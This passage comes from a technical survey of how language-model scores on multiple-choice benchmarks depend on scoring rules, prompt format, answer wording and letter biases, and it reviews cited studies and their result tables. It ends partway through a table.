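Suppose that "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, leaving 0.10 for all other strings. Even if every other string were another word for a puddle, their combined probability with "puddle" would be only 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. In the spreadsheet example, with only "PC" and "calculator" as options, the strings outside the options have a total probability of 0.74. This exceeds the gap of 0.14 between the two options, so competition could have changed the choice.

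The condition can rule out competition between wordings as the cause of an error, but it cannot show that competition was the cause. The probability outside the options, 1 − M, includes replies such as "I don't know" and the openings of unrelated sentences, so a large value does not mean that many synonyms are competing. The calculation also assumes that no option is the beginning of another, which was untrue for at most 24 of the 1,140 MMLU questions in the experiments and for 5 of the 500 from CommonsenseQA.

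### Listing the options in the prompt

A model that sees the options can learn which wordings count as answers, so it should give them more probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA with zero to eight demonstrations. Their three prompt formats correspond to the cloze, hybrid and lettered formats. The three base models were OPT 30B from Meta and two sizes of GPT-3, curie and davinci. The other three models, which had further training on instructions, were davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003 from OpenAI and FLAN-T5 XXL from Google. The table gives their MMLU results with one demonstration, in percentages. "Mass" is M, the total probability on the options.

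| Model | Cloze: mass | Cloze: accuracy | Hybrid: mass | Hybrid: accuracy | Lettered: mass | Lettered: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| curie | 2.6 | 34.2 | 57.9 | 31.2 | 98.5 | 26.4 |
| OPT 30B | 2.5 | 33.9 | 71.4 | 30.8 | 97.9 | 27.3 |
| davinci | 4.4 | 38.5 | 80.1 | 38.1 | 98.7 | 41.2 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 3.4 | 38.1 | 85.2 | 38.6 | 97.6 | 40.1 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 3.4 | 34.2 | 92.9 | 52.9 | 99.4 | 54.3 |
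| text-davinci-003 | 4.9 | 47.5 | 95.0 | 64.4 | 99.9 | 65.3 |

Listing the options raised the probability mass on the answer choices for every model, from under 5% to nearly 100% in the lettered format. Accuracy rose with it only for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003. For curie and OPT 30B, accuracy fell as the mass rose, almost to the level of guessing. The loss was larger on CommonsenseQA, where random guessing scores 20%. OPT 30B scored 57.4% there in the cloze format, 35.4% in the hybrid and 18.4% in the lettered one, and even davinci dropped from 63.5% to 48.3%. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that such models do better with the bare question because it is closest to the text prediction they were trained on.

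Mass and accuracy also depended on different parts of the prompt. Without demonstrations, showing the MMLU options alone raised the mass from about zero to 67% on average. Adding the question raised mass by only three more points but accuracy by 12. The options show a model which strings are acceptable, and the question helps it choose between them.

The same experiments tested PMI, which raised accuracy in 88 of 90 comparisons when the prompt did not list the options. The two exceptions were small losses for OPT 30B on CommonsenseQA. Wiegreffe and colleagues also reproduced the most striking result from 2021. On OpenBookQA without demonstrations, PMI raised davinci's accuracy from 33.6% to 57.8%, compared with 33.2% to 58.0% in the original. The gain varied greatly between question sets. With one demonstration, it was 20 to 26 points on OpenBookQA but only 1 to 6 points on MMLU.

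In the lettered format, PMI usually lowered the accuracy of the stronger models. With one demonstration on MMLU, it cut davinci from 41.2% to 28.8%, FLAN-T5 from 54.3% to 38.3% and text-davinci-003 from 65.3% to 52.9%. The baseline in this format is the probability of each letter after "Answer:" without the options listed, which probably has little to do with how the model treats the letters when the options are listed. For the prompts that list options, Wiegreffe and colleagues also tried a baseline that included the list, but it did worse than "Answer:" alone. They recommended testing base models in the cloze format with normalisation, and instruction-tuned models in the lettered format without it.

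### How many errors competition explains

Competition between wordings is a real effect but probably only one of several causes of error. In the cloze format, with one demonstration on MMLU, the condition for ruling out an effect of competition was met on fewer than 4% of questions for each of the six models. Competition could therefore explain many cloze errors, but this result doesn't show that it does.

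Models still make errors when competing wordings could not have changed their answers. With one demonstration in the lettered format, text-davinci-003 met the condition on every MMLU question and still got 35% of them wrong. This result is not decisive, because letters have no synonyms and some mistakes may come from trouble with the letters. The hybrid format is a fairer test because the model scores the full answer texts. In that format, FLAN-T5 met the condition on 88.9% of the MMLU questions and answered 52.9% correctly. So on at least 36% of all the questions, it was wrong and competition could not have been responsible.

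The comparison is more direct for davinci, which assigned a total probability of 4% to the MMLU options in the cloze format and 80% in the hybrid format, while its accuracy stayed at 38%. If competing wordings had caused a large part of its cloze errors, accuracy should have risen. However, listing the options also changes the task, so a loss from the unfamiliar layout could have cancelled a gain from less competition, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

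PMI's gains alone do not show how much competing wordings lower accuracy, because PMI changes several things at once. On OpenBookQA, Holtzman and colleagues found that PMI improved the largest GPT-3's accuracy by 24.8 points over the raw sum. The per-token mean, which does not correct for synonyms, alone gained 10.6 points. PMI also penalises answers that are common in general. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe this as a new competition among questions. An answer that suits many questions gets a low PMI score on each one, even when it is correct. On MMLU, PMI adds only a few points, so competing wordings are unlikely to be the main reason for wrong answers. Missing knowledge remains a more plausible reason for models that score below 50%.

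### Choosing a correction after 2023

Later researchers mostly stopped looking for a single correction and chose a scoring rule to suit each task. The largest comparison came from work on languages other than English. In 2024, Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* introduced FineTasks, a collection of tests for models in early training. To choose the tests, Hugging Face trained 49 models of 1.5 billion parameters and ran 185 candidates in nine languages, including Chinese, French, Swahili and Telugu. It used the cloze format without demonstrations and compared the raw sum, the per-character mean, the per-token mean and PMI. A good rule had to give scores that were above chance, rose during training, varied little between repeated training runs and ranked the models consistently.

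No rule won on all of these criteria. Sometimes one gave a steadier rise and another gave less noise, and the team then often settled the matter by looking at which rule it had selected for the same test in another language. The recommendations that came out of this work favor length normalisation as the general choice. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *DCAD-2000*, who used FineTasks to compare collections of training text, state them in three parts:

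- Per-token and per-character scores are the most reliable overall.
- PMI does best on complex reasoning and knowledge tasks.
- The raw sum works well when the options differ little from each other.

They add that the best rule depends more on the language than on the task, and they recommend reporting the higher of the per-token and per-character accuracies. This raises every score slightly, by an amount that differs between models.

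Published practice now follows this division. *FineWeb2* (2025), the multilingual training dataset for which Hugging Face developed the tests, uses the per-token mean by default, which is safe because all the models share one tokenizer. It keeps PMI for harder sets such as AGIEval and translated versions of MMLU. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies PMI to ARC Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA and the per-character mean to ARC Easy, HellaSwag and MMLU. Its PMI baseline is the general word "Answer:", as in some of the GPT-3 tests, rather than a phrase written for each task.

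The maximum PMI depends on the answer. Since L is never above zero, L − L₀ cannot exceed −L₀, so a rare answer has a higher maximum than a common one. In the insulin example, "Liver" could score at most 7, while the pituitary option could reach 19. *ANPMI* (2025) divides the PMI by this maximum, so that every option can score at most 1. For the insulin question, this gives 0.57 for "Liver", 0.67 for the beta cells and 0.54 for the pituitary gland, so the correct answer still scores highest.

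PMI can raise accuracy without giving a more useful score. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* compared PMI with the raw sum and the per-character mean on 2-billion-parameter models, using pairs of test set-ups that differed only in the scoring rule. PMI's scores were further above chance in 66% of its comparisons, but they rose more steadily during training in only 18%. The first advantage disappeared on larger models. A developer who wants to know whether a model is still learning would therefore do better with another rule.

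## Experiments that reword the answer options

PMI and length normalisation adjust an answer's score but not its wording. A more direct experiment is to reword the answer, keeping its meaning, and score it again. For example, the question "Which condition is the leading risk factor for stroke?" might have "high cholesterol" as a wrong option. One examiner might write the right answer as "hypertension" and another as "high blood pressure". The probabilities below are invented.

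| Answer | Probability of each token | Log-likelihood | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hypertension (right) | hyp 0.01, ertension 0.90 | −4.71 | −2.36 | −0.393 |
| high blood pressure (right) | high 0.12, blood 0.60, pressure 0.98 | −2.65 | −0.88 | −0.140 |
| high cholesterol (wrong) | high 0.12, chol 0.20, esterol 0.99 | −3.74 | −1.25 | −0.234 |

The model gets the question wrong under all three rules when the correct answer is written as "hypertension", but right under all three when it is written as "high blood pressure". The model gives these two wordings together more than three times the probability of the wrong answer.

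Many paraphrase tests reword only the question. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), for example, one model rewrites the question for another and leaves the options unchanged. These tests don't reword the answer text that the cloze format scores.

### ParaEval

In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) reword the answer options with a method they call ParaEval.

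1. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, answers the question in its own words. If the answer is correct, it becomes an extra wording of the right option.
2. Claude then paraphrases all the options, right and wrong, in one request. The instructions ask for short, medium and long versions with different vocabulary and word order.
3. A program removes duplicates, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. It also removes any paraphrase that matches a wording of a different option, but it never removes an original.
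4. The model under test scores every remaining wording, up to six for each option including the original.
5. Each option keeps its highest log-likelihood, and the option with the highest result is the model's choice.

The score of option i is the highest log-likelihood among its wordings aᵢⱼ, given the question q: sᵢ = maxⱼ log P(aᵢⱼ | q). Two of the researchers checked 20 English and 20 Spanish paraphrases by hand and rejected one, an English paraphrase that replaced a pair of terms with a description when the question asked for terms. This sample is small. Step 1 may also slightly favor the correct option, because only that option can receive Claude's spontaneous answer.

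To measure how much a score depends on wording, the researchers wanted models that had the same knowledge but tended to phrase it differently. They trained English and Spanish models from scratch with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The Spanish training text was a machine translation of the English text, and each language had its own tokenizer, with about the same number of characters per token. They also trained a 1B English model on text that had been machine-translated into Spanish and back.

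The tests were ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU, in both languages, with five demonstrations and answers scored by the raw sum. The table shows the accuracy of the 1B models in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | English, standard | Spanish, standard | English, ParaEval | Spanish, ParaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 72.3 | 70.0 | 70.5 | 70.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 38.6 | 37.5 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
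| HellaSwag | 44.4 | 43.6 | 41.3 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 33.5 | 30.9 | 34.4 | 33.9 |

ParaEval reduced the gap between the languages to half a point or less on every test. The gap between the 8B models on MMLU also fell, from 3.4 points to 0.4. The model trained on back-translated English had scored 2.3 points below the ordinary English model on ARC-Easy, and that gap fell to 0.1. On HellaSwag it went from 4.4 points behind to 1.3 points ahead. In an earlier zero-shot run on ARC-Easy, normalisation had done much less to close the gap between the languages. The English model led by 5.3 points under the raw sum, 8.0 under the per-token mean and 4.4 under PMI.

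Janeiro and colleagues conclude that the original gaps were false. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that models learn the same facts from the same documents in two languages, which is plausible but hard to prove. In its favor, the two 1B models scored 33.1% and 33.2% on ARC-Easy when they had to write the answers. But on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with written answers, the English 1B model stayed 4.4 points ahead even after the researchers accepted more wordings as correct. The gap fell below two points only when they used other language models to judge the answers.

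The result also depends on the scoring rule. Under the per-character mean, ParaEval narrowed the gap on ARC-Easy only from 4.3 points to 2.5, and both models lost accuracy. The paper reports different changes for length-normalised scores elsewhere, so these figures are less certain than the raw-sum ones. Large open models also kept much of their gap. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B's English lead fell from 7.3 points to 4.1, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 5.0 to 4.5. These models were trained on much more English than Spanish, so some of the remaining gap is probably real.

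### Right and wrong options gain almost equally

Taking the best of several wordings can raise an option's score but never lower it, so the effect on accuracy depends on whether right or wrong options gain more. In the 1B English model on ARC-Easy, the log-likelihood of wrong options rose by 1.79 on average and that of right options by 1.50. This made a typical wrong option about six times as probable and a typical right one about 4.5 times as probable. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points.

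On ARC-Challenge in Spanish, right options gained 1.83 and wrong ones 1.71. Janeiro and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 4.0 points, but in their detailed results that figure appears only for the 3B model with paraphrases written by GPT-5. With Claude's paraphrases, accuracy rose by 2.7 points for the 3B model and 2.6 for the 8B model. Across both languages and all three model sizes, the gains for right and wrong options usually differed by less than 0.3.

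The averages differed only slightly, but many individual answers changed. In English, 102 ARC-Easy questions went from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. In Spanish, 126 went from wrong to right and 124 from right to wrong. About one answer in ten changed, although the Spanish model's accuracy hardly moved. The table shows four of the English changes, with log-likelihoods in brackets.

| Subject | Right option | Competing wrong option | Result |
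|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology | "parasite-host" (−4.2) became "parasitism" (−0.5) | "mutualism" (−3.6), unchanged | Wrong to right |
| Identifying minerals | "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" (−28.9) became "Streak test" (−10.6) | "Weigh the mineral" (−11.6), unchanged | Wrong to right |
| Speed at depth | "They slow down" (−9.9) became "Their speed decreases" (−8.2) | "They speed up" (−12.5) became "Their speed increases" (−8.1) | Right to wrong |
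| Genetics | "Genes control inherited traits in organisms" (−20.1) became "Genes govern heritable traits" (−17.4) | "Genes are able to disappear and reappear in later generations" (−30.3) became "Genes can skip generations" (−12.7) | Right to wrong |

In the question about speed, the model had apparently chosen the right answer because "They slow down" was the more familiar phrase. Once both options had parallel wording, their scores were almost equal. The genetics example is less convincing because traits do skip generations, so the paraphrase is closer to the truth than the original was. The automatic checks look for duplicates and can't detect a change like this.

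Janeiro and colleagues also reworded only the correct answers. This raised the 1B English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy from 72.3% to 79.9%, which they took as evidence that the benchmark's wording had hidden some of the model's knowledge. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

The one-sided test can't support that reading, because it gives the right answer more chances to get the highest score. Suppose a model has no relevant knowledge and scores each string independently at random. If the right option has six wordings and the three wrong options have one each, the highest of the nine scores belongs to the right option 6 times out of 9, or 67% of the time. Wordings of the same answer have similar scores, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 25%. On MMLU, the one-sided test raised the 1B English model's accuracy from 33.3% to 62.5%, which is below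 the 67% that random scoring could produce. When all the options had paraphrases, its accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

### Ways that wording affects a score

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) explains that cloze scoring does not separate how likely a text is as an answer from how likely it is as ordinary language. Several features of an option's wording change how likely it is as language.

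**Rare terms.** *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that models are more accurate when the right answer is a probable string, even in tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer and probability should not matter. In the ParaEval results, models tended to favor the usual name of a thing over its definition, such as "speed of movement" over "the rate of the motion".

The raw sum favors short answers, so the winning paraphrase is often shorter than the original. Janeiro and colleagues checked whether this determined their results. ParaEval chose the shortest option in 33.8% of the English questions, the same share as standard scoring, and always choosing the shortest would have scored only about 25%. Shortening therefore seems to raise the scores of all the options without consistently favoring one. It may still hurt a right answer that needs a qualification to be true, because a paraphrase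 can't drop the qualification without changing the meaning.

Medicine has technical and everyday words for the same things. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen et al., 2024) replaced generic drug names with brand names in two sets of medical exam questions, and physicians reviewed the result. Zero-shot accuracy fell by 4% on average, and Llama-3-70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. In a separate test, though, the larger models matched brand names to generic names more than 97% of the time. The study replaced names in the questions as well as the answer options, so the changes affected more than the scoring of the answers.

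Part of that loss may occur because many generic names have an ending that shows the type of drug, such as "-olol" for beta blockers, and brand names usually don't. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a report on the open model Olmo 3, found little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51–59% of the drugs tested. For another 12–18%, the model's behavior seemed to depend on parts of the name. Technical wording can therefore raise a model's score even if the model knows nothing about the drug itself.

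**Capital letters and spacing.** "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front can be three different tokens. In *RAMP*, Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026) asked three small vision-language models whether pictures contained certain objects, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Scoring each answer by its most probable spelling changed the models' accuracy by +3.2, −4.0 and +1.4 points on the same 500 questions.

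Scores also depend on how the answer letter is tokenized. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models on MMLU in the lettered format, scoring each answer both as a bare letter and as a letter joined to the space before it. All 15 did better with the joined token, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, and the top model changed from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. On HellaSwag, the difference reached 11 points for one model.

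Gu and colleagues recommend putting a space before each letter in the list of options, so that the letter in the list and the letter in the answer are the same token. The extra space didn't help the one model that *Mind the Gap* tested this way, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 63.3% with it and 63.9% without it.

**Distractors by another writer.** If one person or program writes the right answers and another writes the wrong ones, a difference in style or length can reveal which is which. HellaSwag is the obvious example, since a language model wrote its wrong endings. When Claude paraphrased all the endings, accuracy in English fell by 2.8 to 3.3 points for six models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. This suggests that awkward wrong endings had been helping the models.

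But the drop in scores depends on which model writes the paraphrases. With Gemini's paraphrases, the three models that Janeiro and colleagues trained scored within half a point of their original results, and the gap between English and Spanish barely changed. The choice of paraphrasing model makes little difference on ARC and MMLU but a larger one on HellaSwag, although the researchers say it doesn't matter.

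### Famous names among the options

An option can also be more familiar because the thing it names is famous. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this on 22 open models and 12,210 questions from four sets, mostly about people, places and other named things. They measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024, rescaled so that the most popular option in each question scored 1. An option without a Wikipedia page scored 0.

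For each question, GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers with different levels of fame. A program then chose three of them by page views alone, using a different rule for each of six versions. The question and the right answer stayed the same, except in the last version, where "None of the above" replaced the right answer. The models saw lettered options and no demonstrations. The correlation in the table is between whether the model was right and the popularity of the option it chose. A negative value means the model was wrong more often when it chose popular options.

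| Wrong options | Correlation, MuSiQue questions | Accuracy, all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.23 | 42.5% |
| The three most popular, all above the right answer | −0.86 | 43.8% |
| Three steps of popularity, all above the right answer | −0.70 | 42.4% |
| The most popular and two of medium popularity | −0.52 | 40.1% |
| All less popular than the right answer | +0.20 | 43.3% |
| The most popular and two of the least popular | −0.45 | 14.5% |

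Abdallah and colleagues present the strong negative correlations as evidence that models systematically choose famous wrong answers. Much of the correlation comes from the experiment's design. If every wrong option is more popular than the right one, a model that makes a mistake always picks a more popular option, whatever the reason for the mistake. Even a model that guessed at random would show a strong negative correlation.

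Accuracy is a better guide, and it hardly changed. Models scored 43.8% when all the wrong options were more famous than the right answer and 43.3% when all were less famous. On average, a model answered about 16% of the questions correctly only when the wrong options were less famous, and the accuracy figures imply that it answered about 17% correctly only when they were more famous. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous names can be easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question, so fame and relevance changed together.

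A correction that lowers the scores of popular options raised accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8% in the version with the most famous wrong options. This gain is unsurprising, since always choosing the least popular option would have scored 100% on that version.

Scoring the likelihood of the whole answer text instead of a letter gave nearly the same correlations. For Llama-3-8B, the correlation went from −0.23 with random wrong options to −0.85 with the most popular ones, compared with −0.21 and −0.87 with letter scoring. Accuracy was two to three points lower than with letter scoring. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the letters, but this check can't remove the effect of the design.

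They also computed each name's average log-probability per token without any question, and its correlation with page views averaged 0.70 over the 22 models. In the cloze format, a famous name therefore tends to start with a higher score before the question has any effect. Domain-conditional PMI is meant to remove this kind of advantage.

The best evidence for a real preference for famous options comes from a test in which five models first answered the MuSiQue questions in writing, without options. In the 1,529 cases where a model wrote the right answer, it chose that answer only 52% of the time when the other options were the three most famous wrong ones. Trouble with the lettered format may explain some of those errors, but Abdallah and colleagues don't give the matching figure for random wrong options, which would help show how many.

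### Does recognising one wording count as knowledge?

One defence of ordinary scoring is that a model knows an answer less well if it recognises only one wording of it. A nurse who knew a drug only by its generic name would have a gap in knowledge, and patients often use brand names when they ask a medical chatbot about drugs. The 4% loss that Gallifant and colleagues found is therefore relevant to anyone choosing a model for such a chatbot.

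ParaEval deliberately ignores this kind of weakness. It takes the best wording because it tests whether the model has the fact in any form. Janeiro and colleagues also tried averaging the log-likelihoods of all the wordings, which rewards a model for doing well on every version. On ARC-Easy, the 1B English model scored 67.2% with averaging and 70.5% with the best wording, while the Spanish one scored 62.4% and 70.2%. The average is an imperfect measure of weak knowledge, since one clumsy paraphrase can lower the score of a right answer that the model would choose in any normal wording.

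The defence doesn't justify the standard score, which uses only one wording. A model that chooses the right answer in six wordings gets the same point as one that chooses it only in the examiner's wording. For some of the 149 English questions that went from right to wrong, such as the one about speed, the original point depended on a familiar phrase. If consistency is part of knowledge, evaluators should score several wordings and report how often the model's choice stays the same.

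Rewording often has little effect on a model's overall score, because gains and losses mostly cancel. It matters more in comparisons between models that learned from differently worded text. The back-translated model scored 4.4 points lower on HellaSwag despite training on the same documents, so a gap of that size between two such models may not reflect any difference in what they know.

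## Experiments that change the prompt, and the effect of model size

Evaluators can change a model's score by altering only the text around a question and its answers, for example by listing the options with letters, placing solved examples before the question, or dropping the line that names the subject. The effect depends on the model. A prompt that suits a strong model can reduce a weaker one to chance on questions that it answers fairly well in another format.

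### Cloze and lettered prompts in 2022

Before 2022, nearly all developers of large models used the cloze format for multiple-choice questions. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Joshua Robinson and two colleagues at Brigham Young University argued that this had made the models look weaker than they were. They tested OpenAI's base model GPT-3 and two models that OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further, InstructGPT to follow instructions and Codex on computer code. Every prompt had five demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the cloze figure is the best result among the raw sum, the per-token mean and PMI.

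| Test | GPT-3: cloze | GPT-3: lettered | InstructGPT: cloze | InstructGPT: lettered | Codex: cloze | Codex: lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 57.4 | 41.4 | 58.4 | 77.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 76.4 | 70.8 | 82.4 | 97.6 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| RACE, middle school | 57.2 | 50.2 | 66.8 | 89.6 | 67.0 | 89.2 |

GPT-3 and InstructGPT were only one point apart on OpenBookQA in the cloze format, but InstructGPT was 36 points ahead in the lettered format. Both models learned most of their school science from the same original training, so the larger gap probably reflects how well they could use the letters.

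Robinson and colleagues call this ability symbol binding, meaning that a model connects each letter with the option beside it. They give an example in which GPT-3 failed to do so. The options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and GPT-3 gave "A" the highest probability. When the researchers moved French beans to the first place and pizza to the last, GPT-3 still preferred "A". They then measured binding on 100 OpenBookQA questions:

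1. Give the model the same question with its options in every possible order, which makes 24 prompts for four options.
2. For each prompt, note which option stands beside the most probable letter.
3. Find the option that the model chose most often, and compute the share of the 24 prompts in which it chose that option.
4. Average this share over the questions.

A model that always answers "A" scores 25%, since each option is labeled A in a quarter of the orders. A model that chose at random each time would score about 35%, because one option would come up more often than the others by chance. A model that picks the same option in every order scores 100%, even if that option is wrong.

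Codex and the largest InstructGPT had by far the highest scores, and GPT-3 scored about half as high. GPT-2 and a smaller InstructGPT were close to 25%. Demonstrations consistently raised the scores. Size alone did not explain the differences, because GPT-3 scored higher than the slightly larger Jurassic-1 from AI21 Labs. Training on code did not guarantee a high score, since a version of GPT-2 trained on code stayed near the bottom.

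Robinson and colleagues then tested Codex on 20 question sets. The lettered format beat the cloze format by an average of 8.3 points without demonstrations, 12.2 points with one, and 9.7 points with as many as fit in the prompt. They had picked the best cloze scoring rule for each set by its test score, which gave the cloze format an advantage. The cloze format scored higher on four sets, three of which have mostly very short answers that leave less room for wording to distort a cloze score.

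The lettered format was also much less sensitive to changes in the text of the options. Randomly changing the case of letters in the options lowered accuracy by an average of 12.4 points in the cloze format and 1.3 in the lettered one. Adding stray spaces lowered it by 10.3 and 0.5 points respectively. A lettered test therefore avoids most of the problems with rare or awkward wording, but only for a model that can match letters to options. GPT-3 could not do this reliably, and it scored higher with the cloze format on all three sets in the table.

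### Preferences for particular letters

A model that can't connect letters with options still gives one letter the highest probability, and it may favor the same letter every time. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, measured such preferences in five open models. They replaced the question with "Select an answer choice" and every option with the word "choice", so that nothing in the prompt could favor one answer. They then averaged the probability of each letter over all 24 orders. All five models preferred A. (Moore and colleagues call this lettered procedure a "cloze test", so readers should not confuse their results with cloze scores in the usual sense.)

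A model's preference for one letter affects its accuracy because the correct answers in MMLU are not spread evenly across the letters. Averaged over subjects, the correct answer is A for 23.1% of the questions, B for 24.5%, C for 25.4% and D for 27.0%. A model that always answered D would score about 27%, two points above the usual chance level of 25%. GPT-2 almost always answered A, and it scored 23.1% on MMLU.

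To separate this habit from knowledge, Moore and colleagues made four versions of MMLU, called Nvr-X-MMLU. In each version, one letter is never the right answer, and the right answers move to the other three letters at random. A model's score is its lowest accuracy on the four versions. The table shows the results without demonstrations, in percent.

| Model | Ordinary MMLU | Never A | Never B | Never C | Never D |
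|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.1 | 0.7 | 33.6 | 33.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 2 | 34.8 | 31.4 | 39.8 | 34.6 | 41.7 |
| Mistral | 39.3 | 27.3 | 44.5 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| SOLAR | 56.4 | 50.3 | 62.5 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 62.9 |

Every model did worst when A was never right. Mistral's results roughly fit a strategy of answering correctly when it can and choosing A otherwise. If it can answer 27.3% of the questions, this strategy would score 27.3% when A is never right and 27.3 + 72.7 / 3 = 51.5% in the other versions, where A is right for a third of the remaining questions. Mistral's actual scores in those other versions were between 44.5% and 51.2%. The same calculation for Llama 3 gives 70.7%, far above its actual scores, so Llama 3 relied much less on the letter A.

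Moore and colleagues present the lowest score as a better measure of what a model understands. It removes the points that a model earns from a lucky preference, but it can't restore the points that a model loses when the preference overrides a fact it has learned. Gu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B with five demonstrations, and it scored 50.3% on MMLU in the cloze format and 64.0% in the lettered one, so the lowest score of 27.3% clearly underestimates its knowledge.

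Moore and colleagues also tried to avoid letter preferences by scoring the same word for every answer. They ended the prompt with "answer A is the", then with B, C and D, and compared the probability of the word "best" after each. Because the word doesn't change, how common it is can't affect the comparison. The method weakened the link between letter preference and accuracy for most of the models, but their accuracy was often much lower. On the Nvr-X version, only Llama 3 stayed above 25%.

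This problem can't arise in the cloze format, which has no letters. In lettered tests, scores just above 25% should be interpreted with particular care. Gu and colleagues found that Falcon-7B scored 28.0% on MMLU with letters, only one percentage point more than it would have scored by always answering D.

### Three MMLU scores for one model

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own report. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that tested models on MMLU with five demonstrations but scored the answers differently.

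- The program by MMLU's creators compared the probabilities of the four letters.
- HELM, a testing program from Stanford University, took the text that the model wrote next and counted it as right only if it was the correct letter.
- EleutherAI's program, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of the letter and the option's text.

The prompts also differed a little. The first two programs began the prompt with a line naming the subject. EleutherAI's program left this line out and put "Choices:" before the options. The table gives accuracy in percent.

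| Model | Letter probabilities | Written letter | Letter and answer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Scoring full answers instead of letters lowered the scores of the stronger models and raised those of the weaker ones. Falcon-40B moved from third place to first. With letter scoring, LLaMA-7B led Falcon-7B by almost ten points and appeared to know much more, but with full-answer scoring the two models were less than a point apart.

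For a strong model, scoring the letter together with its answer text should give nearly the same result as scoring the letter alone. The options are in the prompt, so after producing "C." the model only has to copy what follows. If it copied with complete certainty, the text would not change the score, and the model would always choose the most probable letter. LLaMA-65B lost 15 points, so either its copying was uncertain enough to change many choices or the small differences between the prompts had a substantial effect.

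Hugging Face concluded that a shared "MMLU" label is very little evidence that two results are comparable. EleutherAI's volunteers changed their program to match the original one, and Hugging Face then recalculated the leaderboard's scores. A year later, Stanford CRFM tried to produce comparable scores for the major models in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). The group used the same five demonstrations per subject for every model and the same prompts for all of them except Anthropic's Claude. It published all the prompts and predictions, and compared its scores with those that the developers had reported. Gu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that formatting still caused noticeable gaps.

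### Demonstrations and descriptions

The three programs all used five demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show what happens without them. In *Beyond Metrics*, Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024) tested four open models with no demonstrations. They scored each question using the answer letter alone and using the letter with the answer text. The table gives the raw-sum results for the second method, in percent. MedQA consists of questions from medical board exams.

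| Model | MMLU: letter | MMLU: letter and text | MedQA: letter | MedQA: letter and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42.6 | 38.2 | 23.3 | 28.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.1 | 51.0 | 22.9 | 34.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 58.2 | 24.0 | 42.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.5 | 65.8 | 25.1 | 50.8 |

On MMLU, scoring the answer letters and scoring the full answers gave similar results for all four models. On MedQA, every model scored at about the level of guessing with letters, while using the full answers doubled the largest model's score. The models had not simply failed to learn the letter format, since they could use it on MMLU. Some detail of the MedQA prompt or scoring was probably responsible, though Pimentel and colleagues do not say which. An evaluator who saw only the letter scores on MedQA could have concluded that a 70-billion-parameter model had no medical knowledge.

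Mistral's MMLU score of 61.8% is also 22 points higher than the one Moore and colleagues reported, although both teams compared the likelihoods of the answer letters and used no demonstrations. The prompts differed, and Moore and colleagues ended theirs with an open bracket after "the best answer choice is". Scores on this kind of test can therefore depend heavily on small differences in wording.

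With a suitable prompt, five demonstrations may add little to a lettered score. For the first three models in the table, Gu and colleagues' five-shot MMLU scores are two to four points higher than Pimentel and colleagues' zero-shot scores. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different prompts and averaged the subjects differently. Robinson and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with Codex, changing only the number of demonstrations. In the table, "many" means as many demonstrations as fitted in the prompt, except for MMLU, where it means five.

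| Test | Cloze: none | Cloze: one | Cloze: many | Lettered: none | Lettered: one | Lettered: many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
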